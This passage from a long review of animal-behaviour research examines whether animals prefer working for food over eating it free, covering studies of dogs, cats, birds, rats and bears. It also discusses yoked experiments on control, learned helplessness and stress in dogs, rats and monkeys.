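share earned = earned food ÷ (earned food + free food) = 80 ÷ (80 + 320) = 0.2

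Nell would show a preference for work only if she got more than half her food that way. Some researchers would still say she prefers work, because they measure time instead of food. If she eats 320 g from the bowl at 40 g a minute and 80 g from the box at 4 g a minute, she spends 8 minutes at the bowl and 20 at the box. The box then supplies 20% of her food but takes up 71% of her time. Because working for food takes longer than eating from a bowl, measuring time tends to overstate animals' preference for work.

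Real animals, too, can seem to prefer different things depending on the measure. Benedict, a cat in an experiment described below, ate the same amount from a puzzle as from a tray, 83 g each. He spent 87% of his feeding time at the puzzle, but in nine recorded meals he never ate from it first.

The willingness standard makes sense for testing a theory that predicts no work at all while free food remains, since even a little work would then need explaining. But it cannot show that animals would rather work. *Free food or earned food*, the standard review of the subject (Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus, 1997), states in its abstract that animals of many species "prefer to work for food" unless quite hungry, but then describes the evidence as animals that "will work" with free food nearby.

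### Results across species

Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, reviewed the published studies and recorded for each kind of animal whether anyone had found willingness or a preference. Their list has 21 entries, including humans. Every kind of animal on it was willing in at least one study. The results for preference are much less uniform:

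| Preference for earned food | Animals |
|---|---|
| Found | Starlings, red jungle fowl, kea, grey parrots, crows, giraffes (not every individual), Siamese fighting fish, humans |
| Found in some studies but not in others | Rats, pigs, domestic chickens |
| Not found | Domestic cats |
| Never assessed | Grizzly bears, maned wolves, rhesus macaques, Japanese macaques, stump-tailed macaques, chimpanzees, goats, cattle, pigeons |

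So nobody had assessed preference in nine of the 21. These nine include all the monkeys and apes apart from humans, as well as pigeons, although Neuringer's pigeons are among the most famous examples of contrafreeloading.

According to *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo*, captive grizzly bears spent at least part of their time getting food out of ice blocks and boxes when they could have eaten only free food. Maned wolves spent more time searching for food scattered in vegetation than at a tray, and got half of their diet by searching. That is a lot of food to search for unnecessarily, but an animal with no preference would also get half of its diet that way.

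Some entries are also counted as positive on weak evidence. Rothkoff and colleagues list Jensen's study as evidence that rats prefer earned food, although most of his rats ate more of the free food in the dish, and they do not include Taylor's failed replication. An entry can also rest on one small study. The list is better evidence that contrafreeloading is widespread than that any particular species prefers to work.

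### Dogs, cats and budgerigars

Rothkoff and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 38 pet dogs. At each of ten meals, owners put half the dog's food on a plastic tray and half in a snuffle mat, which has fleece strips that the dog has to search with its nose. The mat and tray were the same size and about 60 cm apart. The owner released the dog from about 1.8 m away and filmed it for up to 15 minutes.

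Only one of the 38 dogs, a mixed breed called Karma, met the researchers' threshold for preferring the mat, going to it first at eight of the ten meals. Twenty-two dogs went to the tray first at least eight times, and 15 fell in between. On average, the dogs went to the mat first at 26% of meals. Even Karma's score is weak evidence of a preference. A dog choosing at random would go to the mat first at least eight times out of ten in about one case in 18, so about two of 38 such dogs would do as well as Karma.

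The same dogs were willing to work for food. Thirty went to the mat first at least once. All 38 at some point visited the mat while there was still food on the tray, then went back to the tray. They did this about once a meal on average. However, the researchers could not always tell from the videos whether a dog was eating or only sniffing, so they counted both, and some of this "work" may have been only sniffing. Fourteen dogs emptied both the tray and the mat at every meal, so they chose only which to eat from first.

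Cats are known as the one species that won't work for food when they can get it free. This reputation comes from a 1971 experiment in which six laboratory cats learned to touch a switch for food. When they were also given free food, they ate all of it before touching the switch again. The experimenters kept these cats at 85–90% of their normal weight, so they were probably hungry. For this reason, Delgado, Han and Bain (2021), in *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, tested normally fed pet cats at home. They offered each cat equal amounts of its usual food on a tray and in a puzzle of the same size, from which the cat had to scoop the food with its paws. Each cat had ten 30-minute trials.

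None of the 17 cats that completed the experiment ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. Delgado and colleagues classed four as willing to contrafreeload, five as weakly willing and eight as freeloaders. The four willing cats were also the ones that ate most of the food on offer. A cat that finishes everything necessarily gets half of it from the puzzle, so a share close to half is weak evidence of what it prefers.

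The contrast between cats and other pets largely disappears when the same measure is used for both. Delgado and colleagues' published results for individual cats include which container each cat approached first, even if it only sniffed. On that measure, 14 of the 17 cats (82%) went to the puzzle first at least once, compared with 79% of the dogs. The cats approached the puzzle first in about 23% of trials, and the dogs approached the mat first in 26%. However, only five of the 17 cats ever ate from the puzzle first, and there is no equivalent figure for the dogs.

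Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, tested 12 birds with three kinds of transparent food container. One was open, one had wood shavings over the seed that the bird had to push aside, and the hardest also had plastic wrap over the shavings that the bird first had to peck through. In each ten-minute trial, the bird could choose between two of the three containers.

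When the budgerigars had not been deprived of food, they went to the harder container first in 31 trials and the easier one in 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The group had no preference, but individual birds differed widely. Six spent more than half their time (62% to 98%) at the harder container and counted as strong contrafreeloaders. Three were moderate and one was weak. One bird spent no time at the harder container, and another never made a choice.

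Tao and colleagues based these labels on time, which favours harder containers. They took their cut-offs from the cat study, but Delgado and colleagues had applied them to the amount of food eaten. The four willing cats would also have counted as strong contrafreeloaders if judged by time. Some of the budgerigars' trials also offered a choice between shavings and shavings plus plastic, with no free food. Those trials test whether a bird prefers a harder task to an easier one, rather than whether it will work for food it could have for nothing.

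All three experiments may somewhat overstate how willing animals in general are to work for food. Before the trials began, Delgado and colleagues dropped three cats that refused to eat from the puzzle, and Rothkoff and colleagues dropped a dog that ate only from the tray. Tao and colleagues bought healthy, active birds.

### Hunger, effort and training

Hunger usually makes animals less inclined to work for food when they have a free supply. Mishima cites one early study in which rats earned more food after going longer without it, but most later studies found the opposite. When Tao and colleagues' budgerigars could choose between a plastic-covered container and an open one, they spent less of their time at the covered one after four or eight hours without food. Hunger made no detectable difference when the harder container had only shavings. The researchers always tested the birds in the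 same order, from least to most hungry, so practice or boredom with the task could also have affected the results.

The evidence from dogs is weaker. Dogs whose owners rated them as fatter went to the snuffle mat first more often, and Rothkoff and colleagues suggest that these dogs were less hungry. But a dog may also be fat because it is unusually keen on food. Chickens may be an exception to the general pattern, since *Free and operant feeding in domestic fowls* (Duncan and Hughes, 1972) found no clear effect of hunger on whether the birds worked.

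If hunger reduces contrafreeloading, the animals most likely to work for food they could have for nothing are those that need it least. Feeding captive animals well may therefore make them more interested in earning food.

Animals' preference for earned food also depends on how much work it takes. In *Rats' preference for earned in comparison with free food*, Carder and Berkowitz (1970) found that rats preferred earned food when the work was light. Mishima reports that they did so when a pellet took one or two presses, but preferred free food when it took ten. Budgerigars followed a similar pattern. Across all levels of hunger, they chose the shavings first about as often as the open container (32 times and 30 times). When the harder option also had plastic wrap, they chose it 24 times and the open container 41 times.

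A study by Singh (1970), which Mishima also describes, used a different set-up and did not find this effect. Rats could press a lever for food in one compartment or wait in another, where a timer delivered food at the same average rate. They preferred to press, whether a pellet required one, three or 11 presses. Waiting brought food no sooner than pressing did, so this test differs from one in which rats can eat from a full dish. Even this kind of test has given mixed results, since a 1974 study with similar equipment found that rats preferred the food that came without pressing.

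The effect of training is harder to assess. Jensen's rats worked more after longer training, but most of Taylor's rats still chose the dish after making 1,000 presses. Tao and colleagues trained six of their 12 budgerigars for a week. The trained birds got food in 53% of the trials in which they tried the plastic-covered container, compared with 27% for the untrained birds. They also spent more time at it when the alternative was shavings alone, though training had no detectable effect on which container they chose first. An untrained bird that gives up on the plastic may be willing to work but not know how. Previous experience with puzzles made no detectable difference to the cats or dogs, but both experiments were small.

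Whether the animal can see the food may also affect its choice. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* reports that Mongolian gerbils prefer hard-to-reach food when it is hidden, but take the easy food when they can see both. The dogs in Rothkoff and colleagues' study could see the food on the tray but not in the mat, which may have made the tray more attractive. Findings like this are some of the evidence for the view that animals contrafreeload to gather information.

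### Jungle fowl and White Leghorns

Researchers compared White Leghorns, a chicken breed developed for laying eggs, with red jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of domestic chickens. The Leghorns explored less and worked less for food they could have had for free. Delgado and colleagues mention two possible reasons why domestication might have weakened the tendency to contrafreeload. Breeders may have selected birds that put their energy into growth and eggs rather than other activities. A bird with a steady supply of food also has less need to find out where else it could eat.

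The list by Rothkoff and colleagues seems to give this idea only weak support. None of its 12 undomesticated species has a negative result for preference, whereas rats, pigs, chickens and cats all do. But most of the undomesticated species have only one or two studies, and nobody had assessed preference in six of them. Researchers have studied rats and chickens many times, so they have had more chances to get conflicting results.

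The Leghorns cannot settle the matter either, because they are not typical of domestic chickens, let alone of domestic animals, and their behaviour may result from breeding for egg production in particular. Chickens bred for meat preferred to work for food in one of the studies that Rothkoff and colleagues list. Pigs, goats and cattle also work for food when they have a free supply beside them, so domestication has not removed the tendency in those species. A better test would compare several domestic animals with their closest wild relatives, such as dogs with wolves, on the same task. Leghorns work less than jungle fowl, but they may still do some work.

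### Do most animals prefer to work?

The popular version of these findings is much simpler. UC Davis' announcement of the cat study, *Cats Prefer to Get Free Meals Rather Than Work for Them*, says, "Most animals prefer to work for their food." Rothkoff and colleagues also write that most animals have shown this preference, with cats as the exception.

Their own list gives this little support. At least one study found a preference for work in 11 of the 21 kinds of animal, including humans, but other studies found the opposite in three of those 11. Adding the dogs and budgerigars makes it 11 out of 23, slightly less than half. Untested species might prefer work, but they should be tested before they are counted.

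The statement also leaves out differences between individuals of the same species. Of Jensen's rats, 44% preferred to work, as did 12% of Taylor's rats, half of the budgerigars, 3% of the dogs and none of the cats. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so these figures cannot be used to rank the species, but none of the five experiments found a clear majority that preferred to work.

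Nearly all of the evidence also comes from captivity. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* notes that nobody had reported contrafreeloading in the wild. This may be because unlimited free food is rare there, or because captive animals have little else to do. It is more accurate to say that captive animals of many species will do some work for food while free food is available, especially if they are not very hungry and the work is easy.

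Even a clear preference for work would show only that the animal was motivated to work, not that working made its life better. Boredom is one proposed cause of contrafreeloading. Mink in plain cages seemed bored, and an animal that bored might work at a feeder just for something to do. Its keenness could then reflect how little else there is in the cage. To find out whether work improves welfare, researchers would have to give it to some animals and not others, then compare the welfare of the two groups.

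Working for food may still benefit animals that prefer to get it free. Delgado, who has also studied food puzzles as enrichment, told UC Davis that cats may like puzzles even if they do not prefer them. In some case reports, pet cats lost weight and behaved better after their owners introduced puzzles, but case reports have no comparison group. The evidence for dogs is somewhat better. Most of the dogs in Rothkoff and colleagues' experiment went to the tray before the snuffle mat, yet dogs that spent time on nosework became more optimistic in the judgement bias research described earlier.

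## Why would an animal work when it need not?

Tao and colleagues list five explanations for contrafreeloading (working for food when free food is available) from the 1997 review by Inglis and colleagues, and each leads to different expectations. For example, a rat might work beside a full dish because it has nothing else to do, and a starling might do so to check on a second source of food. The two may behave in much the same way, but the rat might stop if it had more to do in its cage, and the starling might stop if it could see what the second source held.

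| Explanation | Why the animal works | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Prior training | Training has linked the task with food, so the task itself has become rewarding | Untrained animals do not work beside free food |
| Fear of the free food | The animal knows the task but is wary of the new dish | Work stops once the dish is familiar |
| Sensory change | The animal likes any change in what it sees, hears or feels | Tasks that produce more change attract more work, with or without food |
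| Information primacy | Working keeps the animal's knowledge of food sources up to date | Work falls when the animal can check the food in some other way |
| Self-rewarding work | The animal finds the task, or success at it, satisfying | Work continues even when there is nothing to find out |

Other researchers have proposed boredom and play as explanations. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* also describes White's competence theory, a version of the idea that work is its own reward. The theory holds that animals need to control and modify their surroundings, and that success at a task is rewarding because it increases their sense of control. This explanation is the closest to the claim that animals need control and challenge.

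Fear and prior training may account for some of the early results. Jensen's rats had used the lever before they saw the dish, so they may have been wary of the dish or in the habit of pressing the lever. Most of Taylor's rats, which already knew the dish, preferred it. Novelty can also attract animals. Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in Starlings*, point out that an untrained animal may go to the harder food source because it is the new one.

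### What a second food source is worth

Information primacy is based on the fact that food sources change. Inglis and colleagues argue that a poorer source may unpredictably become the best place to feed, so an animal gains by keeping its estimate of that source up to date.

In an invented example, a bird has a full dish and a second site where it has to dig for food. Sampling the second site uses 2 units of energy. If the dish runs out, knowing about that site saves the bird 30 units.

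value of sampling = chance that the dish fails × 30

If the dish has a 10% chance of failing, sampling saves the bird 3 units on average and uses 2, so the bird gains 1. At 1%, sampling saves only 0.3 units, and the bird loses 1.7 on average. The bird breaks even when the chance of failure is 2 ÷ 30, or about 6.7%. But if the second site changes so much that today's sample is no guide to tomorrow, sampling saves nothing, however unreliable the dish is.

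*Unraveling the behavioral mechanisms behind contrafreeloading* (McGowan, 2007) suggests that captive animals keep a motivation to seek food that helped their ancestors survive where food was unpredictable. On this account, when a keeper fills a bowl every morning and the food is almost certain to come, working for food no longer does what it evolved to do. The urge may remain anyway, much as people with plenty to eat still crave sugar.

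An animal that judged the risk of food running out only from its own experience should work less the longer its bowl stays full, as Taylor's rats did. But *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage* (van Zeeland, Schoemaker and Lumeij, 2023) reports that parrots used their feeders just as much at the end of four weeks as at the start, although they had two bowls of the same pellets. That looks more like an urge that does not depend on the current risk.

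Inglis and colleagues also built a model of how much an animal will work for food when it need not (contrafreeloading). According to van Zeeland and colleagues, its three main inputs are how hungry the animal is, what kind of stimulus the food source offers, and how much effort the food takes to get. In the model, the animal weighs the extra energy that work takes against its immediate need for food and the chance to feed more efficiently later if it is less uncertain about its surroundings.

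The model uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the animal is hungry" can be partly true. An invented example is the rule that an animal works a lot if its hunger is low, the effort required is low and its uncertainty about the food source is high. Suppose these conditions are true of a parrot to degrees of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Fuzzy logic commonly takes the lowest of the conditions joined by "and", so the rule applies with a strength of 0.6. If the parrot then misses a meal, "hunger is low" might be true only to a degree of 0.1. The rule would then apply with a strength of 0.1, however uncertain the parrot is about the food source. A full model would combine several such rules into one prediction.

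Van Zeeland and colleagues saw something like this within a single day. In the first hour after feeding, their parrots ate mostly from the bowls, and later turned to the feeders. Hunger may explain the change, but so may the position of the food. Most of the birds preferred to feed high in the cage, and their favourite food source was often nearly empty by the next morning. A bird that had finished the upper bowl may have gone to the hanging feeder because it was closer than the lower bowl.

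### Starlings and hidden food

*Starlings search for food rather than eat freely available identical food* (Inglis and Ferguson, 1986) tested the information primacy theory by varying hunger. Starlings that had gone longer without food searched less, as the theory predicts. But a bird that probes for fun should also stop when it is hungry, so the result fits both explanations. Kacelnik (1987) similarly argued that the study had not ruled out that starlings find probing rewarding in itself.

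Bean and colleagues therefore kept the work the same and varied what the birds could see. They gave eight wild-caught starlings a dish of plain turkey crumbs and, beside it, a dish of crumbs mixed with sand under a thin plastic cover that the birds had to pierce. Each bird had four days with an opaque cover and four with a transparent one. The birds ate more from the covered dish when the cover was opaque, but more from the dish of plain crumbs when it was transparent.

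This is the best single piece of evidence for information primacy. The digging was the same under both covers, so a liking for digging cannot explain the difference. Training cannot explain it either, because the birds had practised with both covers, nor can fear of the free dish, which was the same each time. In a separate test, the birds could not smell which of two dishes of sand held food. The gerbils described earlier behaved the same way.

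Two details fit this explanation less well. During training, when both dishes needed digging, the birds ate as much from under the transparent cover as from under the opaque one, although only the opaque one hid anything. They also kept working at the opaque dish day after day, when they should already have known what was in it. Bean and colleagues suggest that the birds may have needed to keep checking because their own feeding changed the contents. However, the birds would then have had to notice the loss of less than a gram from a 450-gram mixture.

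Their second experiment tested whether the birds learned anything useful. For three days, 12 other starlings had an hour with four dishes that had different coloured rims. One dish was all food, one a quarter food, one an eighth food and one only sand. On the fourth day, Bean and colleagues took away the best dish and filled the other three with only sand, so the birds had to rely on memory. Nine of the 12 went first to the dish that had been a quarter food. When the researchers repeated the test, nine of the 11 birds that chose did the same.

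The birds clearly knew which dish was second best, but those that had eaten more from the poorer dishes did not know it significantly better. In four of five comparisons, the birds that chose correctly had done more of this work on average, but few birds chose wrongly and every difference could have been due to chance. Going without food for eight hours reduced the birds' work without making their choices detectably worse. Perhaps a few pecks are enough to learn what a dish holds. If so, gathering information explains why a starling tries the poorer dish, but not why it eats a third or half of its food there.

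Evidence about uncertainty is harder to interpret. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment by Forkman in which gerbils worked less when the food sources varied a lot from one session to the next. Forkman reasoned that information about such changeable places would be of little use. But the theory could also have explained gerbils working less in constant conditions, where there would have been nothing new to learn, so either result would give it little support. Uncertainty may also have a simpler effect on animals. *How foraging works* (2018) argues that it strengthens the motivation to seek food, and notes that small songbirds eat or hoard more when their access to food is unpredictable.

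### Rats from bare cages

Prior training can't be the whole explanation, because some untrained rats have started working for food beside a full dish. *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats* (Coburn and Tarte, 1976) describes eight rats raised for 39 days after weaning, four in bare surroundings and four in enriched ones. Each rat then lived for 25 or 30 days in a chamber where it could press a lever for pellets or take them from a dish. *Do rats and pigeons readily acquire instrumental responses for food* (Welker and Weidenman, 1978) reports that the dish held 600 fresh pellets a day, yet the four rats from bare surroundings got between 43% and 79% of their food by pressing the lever. The rats from enriched surroundings hardly ever pressed it.

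The enriched rats never learned what the lever did, so the experiment doesn't show that bored animals work and contented ones don't. When Coburn and Tarte took the free food away, these rats still did not press. Coburn and Tarte think the other rats learned quickly because they were more active. A more active rat will bump into the lever more often and so discover that it produces food. Boredom during the test is also a doubtful explanation, because all eight rats were living in the same kind of chamber by then, and it was a step down for the enriched rats.

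Welker and Weidenman warn that there is little evidence that untrained animals learn to work when they have free food. They describe four other rats that spent about 100 days in such chambers and earned only 2% to 13.5% of their pellets. Neuringer's untrained pigeons learned within four days, but there were only two of them. In many studies, rats and pigeons that had already learned the task earned more than 90% of their food during the test sessions. Training is therefore not necessary, but it seems to make a large difference.

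A difficult start in life may also affect how much animals work later. *Early life adversity increases foraging and information gathering in European starlings* studied adult birds that had faced more or less competition for food as nestlings. It treats information about other food sources as insurance against starvation, like body fat. It would make sense for a bird that grew up short of food to seek more of this insurance. This reasoning does not obviously apply to Coburn and Tarte's rats, whose early surroundings differed in how much there was to do.

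### Bears with boxes and parrots with lids

McGowan, Robbins and colleagues (2010), in *Contrafreeloading in grizzly bears*, tested whether bears would investigate concealed food when the same food was freely available. Four bears could choose between apples, salmon, apples frozen in ice, salmon frozen in ice, and plain ice. They spent 1,122 seconds on the free apples and 874 on the free salmon, but only 27 seconds handling the ice with apples and 76 handling the ice with salmon. Only two bears ate anything from the ice, but all four spent longer on ice that contained food than on plain ice.

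Cardboard boxes were more popular, perhaps because they are easier to open. Six bears whose food had been restricted spent 524 seconds on boxes of apples, 105 on empty boxes and 1,060 on free apples. Five of the six ate from the boxes. The bears spent about twice as long on the free apples as on the boxes of apples, so Tao and colleagues are wrong to cite this study as evidence that grizzly bears spent more time opening boxes than taking free food.

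The bears preferred full boxes to empty ones, which counts against sensory change as a complete explanation, since an empty box should have been about as good to tear or push around. McGowan adds in the dissertation that the bears did not always eat the food they got out, so they were not working only to eat. But the experiments cannot separate curiosity about hidden food from ordinary appetite, because a bear that wanted apples would also prefer a box with apples in it.

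Experiments with parrots better test whether animals will work when there is nothing to discover. Pepperberg, in *Inside Dr. Pepperberg's Lab*, describes her student Gabriella Smith's theory that animals contrafreeload, or work for food they could get free, when the task is fun. After testing Grey parrots, Smith tested kea, a famously playful parrot from New Zealand. Eight kea watched the experimenter put food in two clear plastic cups, then chose between them. One cup had a clear lid that they had to pop off.

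Every kea opened the lidded cup in more than 83% of trials when it held the better food, and in at most 17% when it held the worse food. When both cups held the same food, individual kea chose the lidded one in 39% to 50% of trials. Three of the four Greys chose it in 26% to 36% of these trials, and the fourth in 87%.

The birds could see everything in advance, so they cannot have opened the lids to learn about the food. But popping a lid takes very little effort, and a bird with no preference would choose it about half the time. Most of these birds seem to have been indifferent to the extra work or to have mildly disliked it. The Grey that chose the lid in 87% of trials is the clearest exception.

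The other results do not fit the play theory neatly. When offered walnuts with or without the shell, the kea chose the nuts in the shell in only 13 of 160 trials, while two of five Greys preferred to crack their own. Pepperberg points out that kea do not shell nuts in the wild. Her group then tested umbrella cockatoos, which are playful and do shell nuts, but they did not differ significantly from the Greys overall. The four cockatoos chose to work in about 71%, 58%, 25% and 4% of trials.

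JJ, who had the lowest score, lived with a dominant cockatoo that sometimes stole his food, so he had good reason to take the nut he could eat fastest. Poly, who had the highest score, worked less after about two-thirds of the sessions and became more interested in the experimenter.

Play may still be part of the explanation for individual birds. To test this properly, researchers would need to measure how playful a bird is, or how much it enjoys a task, separately from whether it does the task. Otherwise they can call any task a bird takes up "play" and any it refuses "work".

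### Need, boredom or curiosity?

Van Zeeland and colleagues compared 11 healthy Grey parrots from a sanctuary with ten that had damaged their own feathers for at least a year, a sign of long-standing problems. The healthy birds got 39% of their food from pipe feeders, where they had to pick pellets out through holes, and the feather-damaging birds got 21%. If animals worked for food mainly because their lives were poor, the feather-damaging birds should have worked more. The researchers suggest that changes in brain chemistry may have weakened these birds' motivation to forage. An animal that ignores a puzzle feeder therefore may not be content without it.

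Van Zeeland and colleagues go further and call foraging a behavioural need, meaning a strong internal motivation to perform a natural behaviour. Among the feather-damaging birds, the plumage of those that spent more time at the feeders tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.56). With only ten birds, this could be chance, and a bird in better condition may also be more inclined to forage. Their cages held only perches, newspaper, bowls and feeders, so the birds may have used the feeders because they had little else to do.

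McGowan's experiments measured motivation more directly by making it increasingly difficult for mice to reach different resources. The mice were most strongly motivated to reach a place where they could work for food they could have had free, and to reach food items with no nutritional value. This is better evidence of a strong desire than a choice between two dishes, and hunger cannot explain the interest in items with no nutritional value. But it doesn't show that mice are worse off without the opportunity to work for food, as they normally would be if they needed it.

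Curiosity has the strongest support of the three, mainly because starlings and gerbils worked for food they could not see. Boredom probably adds to it in bare cages, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. Information primacy and self-rewarding work could both be true, because the first explains why the urge would have evolved and the second explains what moves the animal at the time. A starling may enjoy poking its beak into places it cannot see into without thinking about future food. It would then be enjoying finding out rather than the effort itself, since starlings did less of the same digging when they could see through the cover.

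This weakens contrafreeloading as evidence that animals need control and challenge. A curious animal might be just as satisfied if a keeper regularly brought it new things to inspect, but an animal that valued its own success would not be. None of these experiments tested this by giving animals the same information with and without the work.

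## Does control help when the animal receives the same things either way?

A starling that digs through sand gets food, exercise and information together, so we can't tell from its digging whether it values getting results by its own efforts. Yoked experiments are a better test because two animals receive the same events, but only one can start or stop them. Most use electric shocks or loud noise, though a few use food, treats or light, which are closer to what a well-kept animal gets from its keepers.

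Much of this research relies on a definition of control by Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*. An animal has control over an outcome if acting changes how likely the outcome is:

probability of the outcome if it acts ≠ probability of the outcome if it does not act

Suppose a rat gets a pellet after half of its lever presses, and also in a fifth of the intervals when it doesn't press. The rat has some control, because pressing makes a pellet more likely. If it also got pellets in half of the intervals without a press, it would have no control, even though half of its presses would still seem to work. A rat therefore has to notice what happens when it doesn't press to find out whether it has control. Englund and Cronin use a stricter definition, which a lever that works half the time would not meet because it doesn't produce food predictably.

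### Dogs that could end a shock

*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) traces the research to an accident at the University of Pennsylvania. Two students found that dogs which had received shocks paired with a tone later failed to learn to jump a low barrier to escape a shock. Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock Upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, found the same without the tone and tested two simple explanations. Dogs that the experimenters had paralysed with the drug curare during the first shocks also failed later, which suggests that the failure did not come from learning to hold still. A stronger shock in the second test did not get the dogs moving either, so they probably had not just got used to shocks.

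Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, then tested whether lack of control was the cause. They strapped 16 dogs into a hammock, one at a time, and gave each 64 shocks to the hind feet, about 90 seconds apart. Eight could end a shock by pressing a panel beside their head. For the other eight, the panels did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as that same shock had, on average, for the dogs with control. Eight more dogs had no shocks at this stage.

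A day later, the shocked dogs had ten trials in a box with two compartments, and the unshocked dogs had the same trials. In each trial, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The shock stopped when the dog jumped a shoulder-high barrier into the other compartment, or after 50 seconds if it didn't jump. A dog that jumped before the shock started avoided it.

| Earlier treatment | Average time to jump (60 seconds if the dog never did) | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
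|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Shocks the dog could not end | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The dogs without control had pressed the panels at first but typically stopped after about 30 shocks. A week after the box test, Seligman and Maier retested the six dogs that had failed it, and five still never escaped.

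The yoking was looser than in the example of Ana and Bo. Baratta and colleagues describe each dog without control as having a partner whose presses ended the shock for both, but the original experiment used group averages for the shock lengths instead of pairing the dogs. This probably made little difference, because the total amount of shock was the same in both groups. It matters more that Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs that had not learned to press the panel, while the other groups had no such test to remove poor learners. One of the two escaped normally when they tested it in the box 48 hours later, but this is weak evidence that dropping the dogs made no difference, because Overmier and Seligman had found that the effect of a single session of shocks was gone by then. Even if both dogs had failed, though, the result would have been two failures out of ten dogs with control, against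 six out of eight without it.

In a second experiment, nine dogs had ten trials in the box, where they could escape the shocks, before they received inescapable shocks in the hammock. In the hammock, these dogs pressed the useless panels more than dogs without this experience. Back in the box, they escaped about as well as dogs that had never had inescapable shocks. Seligman and Maier later tested nine more dogs whose first shocks in the box were also inescapable, and these dogs were not protected. The earlier dogs therefore seem to have benefited from having escaped, not just from being familiar with the box and its shocks. Researchers call this effect immunisation.

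Maier and Seligman report that of about 150 dogs given inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly a third later escaped normally, while about 5% of several hundred dogs not given such shocks failed to learn to escape. They suspect that the dogs' lives before they reached the laboratory explain these exceptions. In *Nontransient learned helplessness*, Seligman and Groves (1970) found that beagles raised in cages were more susceptible than mongrels of unknown history, which may have had more chances to control what happened to them. The two groups also differed in breed, so this is only weak evidence that earlier experience matters. The same experiment showed that repeated sessions of inescapable shock, spaced out over time, could leave dogs passive a week later.

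The passivity was also reversible. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) reports that dogs recovered after the experimenters repeatedly compelled them to make the movement that ended the shock. The dogs had always been able to jump. Maier and Seligman mention that a dog that had sat through repeated shocks would often jump over the barrier when someone opened a door on the far side at the end of the session.

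Rats were harder to make passive than dogs, partly because the tests were too easy. Seligman and Beagley (1975), in *Learned helplessness in the rat*, found that earlier inescapable shock did not stop rats from pressing a bar once to end a shock, but did interfere when they had to press it three times. Researchers have since found similar effects in many species. *Basomedial amygdala activity in mice reflects specific and general aversion uncontrollability* (2021) describes mice that became slower to escape after shocks they could not end, and cites earlier evidence that such mice do not differ from the others in sensitivity to pain. Even fruit flies walk less and are slower to escape after heat pulses they cannot control, according to *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*. The effect doesn't require a dog's intelligence, so it is less likely to depend on anything like despair.

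### Ulcers, noise and the executive monkeys

Physical damage is more direct evidence of poor welfare than a dog's failure to jump, which shows only that it has learned less than other dogs. The psychologist Jay Weiss worked with rats in groups of three. One rat could switch off shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, another received the same shocks without control, and the third received none. In a textbook figure based on this work, Macmillan's *Health consequences of a loss of control*, the rats with control were no more likely to develop ulcers than the unshocked rats, while the rats without control were more likely to. In *Psychological Factors in Stress and Disease*, Weiss (1972) concluded that psychological factors were the main cause of the ulcers. This result should matter as much to someone who judges welfare by health as to someone who judges it by feelings.

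Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976) measured stress hormones in rhesus monkeys exposed to an unpleasant noise. According to Englund and Cronin, monkeys that could control the noise with a lever had about as much cortisol as monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys without control had more. But Baratta and colleagues report that in rats given tail shocks, stress hormones rise just as much, and for as long, whether or not the rat can end the shocks. The monkeys' result may hold only for milder stress, since tail shock is probably more severe than noise, though the species also differ. Together, the results don't support a general rule that control lowers stress hormones.

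In the best-known experiment of this kind, the animals with control did worse. Joseph Brady and his colleagues reported in 1958 on four pairs of monkeys. In each pair, one monkey, the "executive", could press a lever to put off the next shock. According to the company BioSource Software, both monkeys got a half-second shock if the executive was too slow, and the sessions lasted six hours, twice a day, for weeks. The executives developed severe ulcers and began to die, while their partners stayed relatively healthy. Gizmodo's *The problem with the famously godawful executive monkey* reports that Brady saw the most stomach acid during the rest periods and suspected that the responsibility had been too much for the executives.

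Brady's apparent evidence that control can be a burden may reflect how he chose his executive monkeys. He picked the ones that responded fastest instead of assigning them at random, and the fast responders may already have been more anxious or more prone to ulcers. With only four pairs, such a difference could easily have produced the whole result. Later researchers, including Weiss, did not replicate the result when they assigned animals to the two positions at random.

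Weiss still thought that control could be harmful under some conditions. In 1971 he proposed that an animal's risk of ulcers rises with the number of responses it makes to cope with a threat, and falls with the amount of feedback it gets that a response has worked. A rat that turns a wheel and feels the shock stop has made one response and had clear feedback. An executive monkey had to keep pressing for hours, and a press that worked prevented a shock but gave the monkey no signal that it was safe for a while.

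Weiss tested this by changing the feedback. Rats had fewer ulcers if a tone sounded each time they successfully dealt with a shock. When the response that ended the shocks also delivered a brief shock, rats with control developed worse ulcers than their yoked partners. This is much better evidence than Brady's that control can do harm, because the result did not depend on which animals the experimenter picked. It also suggests that a lever in an enclosure may not help an animal that must use it constantly and cannot tell whether it works.

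Feedback also matters for interpreting yoked experiments, because usually only the animal with control knows what is coming, as Ana did with her lamp. Dess and colleagues (1983) gave dogs shocks either with or without a warning tone. In a later test, the dogs that had received no warnings produced two to three times as much stress hormone as those that had. Some of what looks like a benefit of control may therefore come from knowing what will happen. A keeper could provide much of that benefit without giving the animal any control, for example by ringing a bell before cleaning the cage.

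### Is it harm or lack of control that makes animals passive?

Seligman and Maier originally thought that a dog learned from inescapable shock that nothing it did mattered, expected the same in the box, and so gave up. They called this learned helplessness. In 2016 they reversed this explanation, concluding that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged harm and that an animal can instead learn that it has control.

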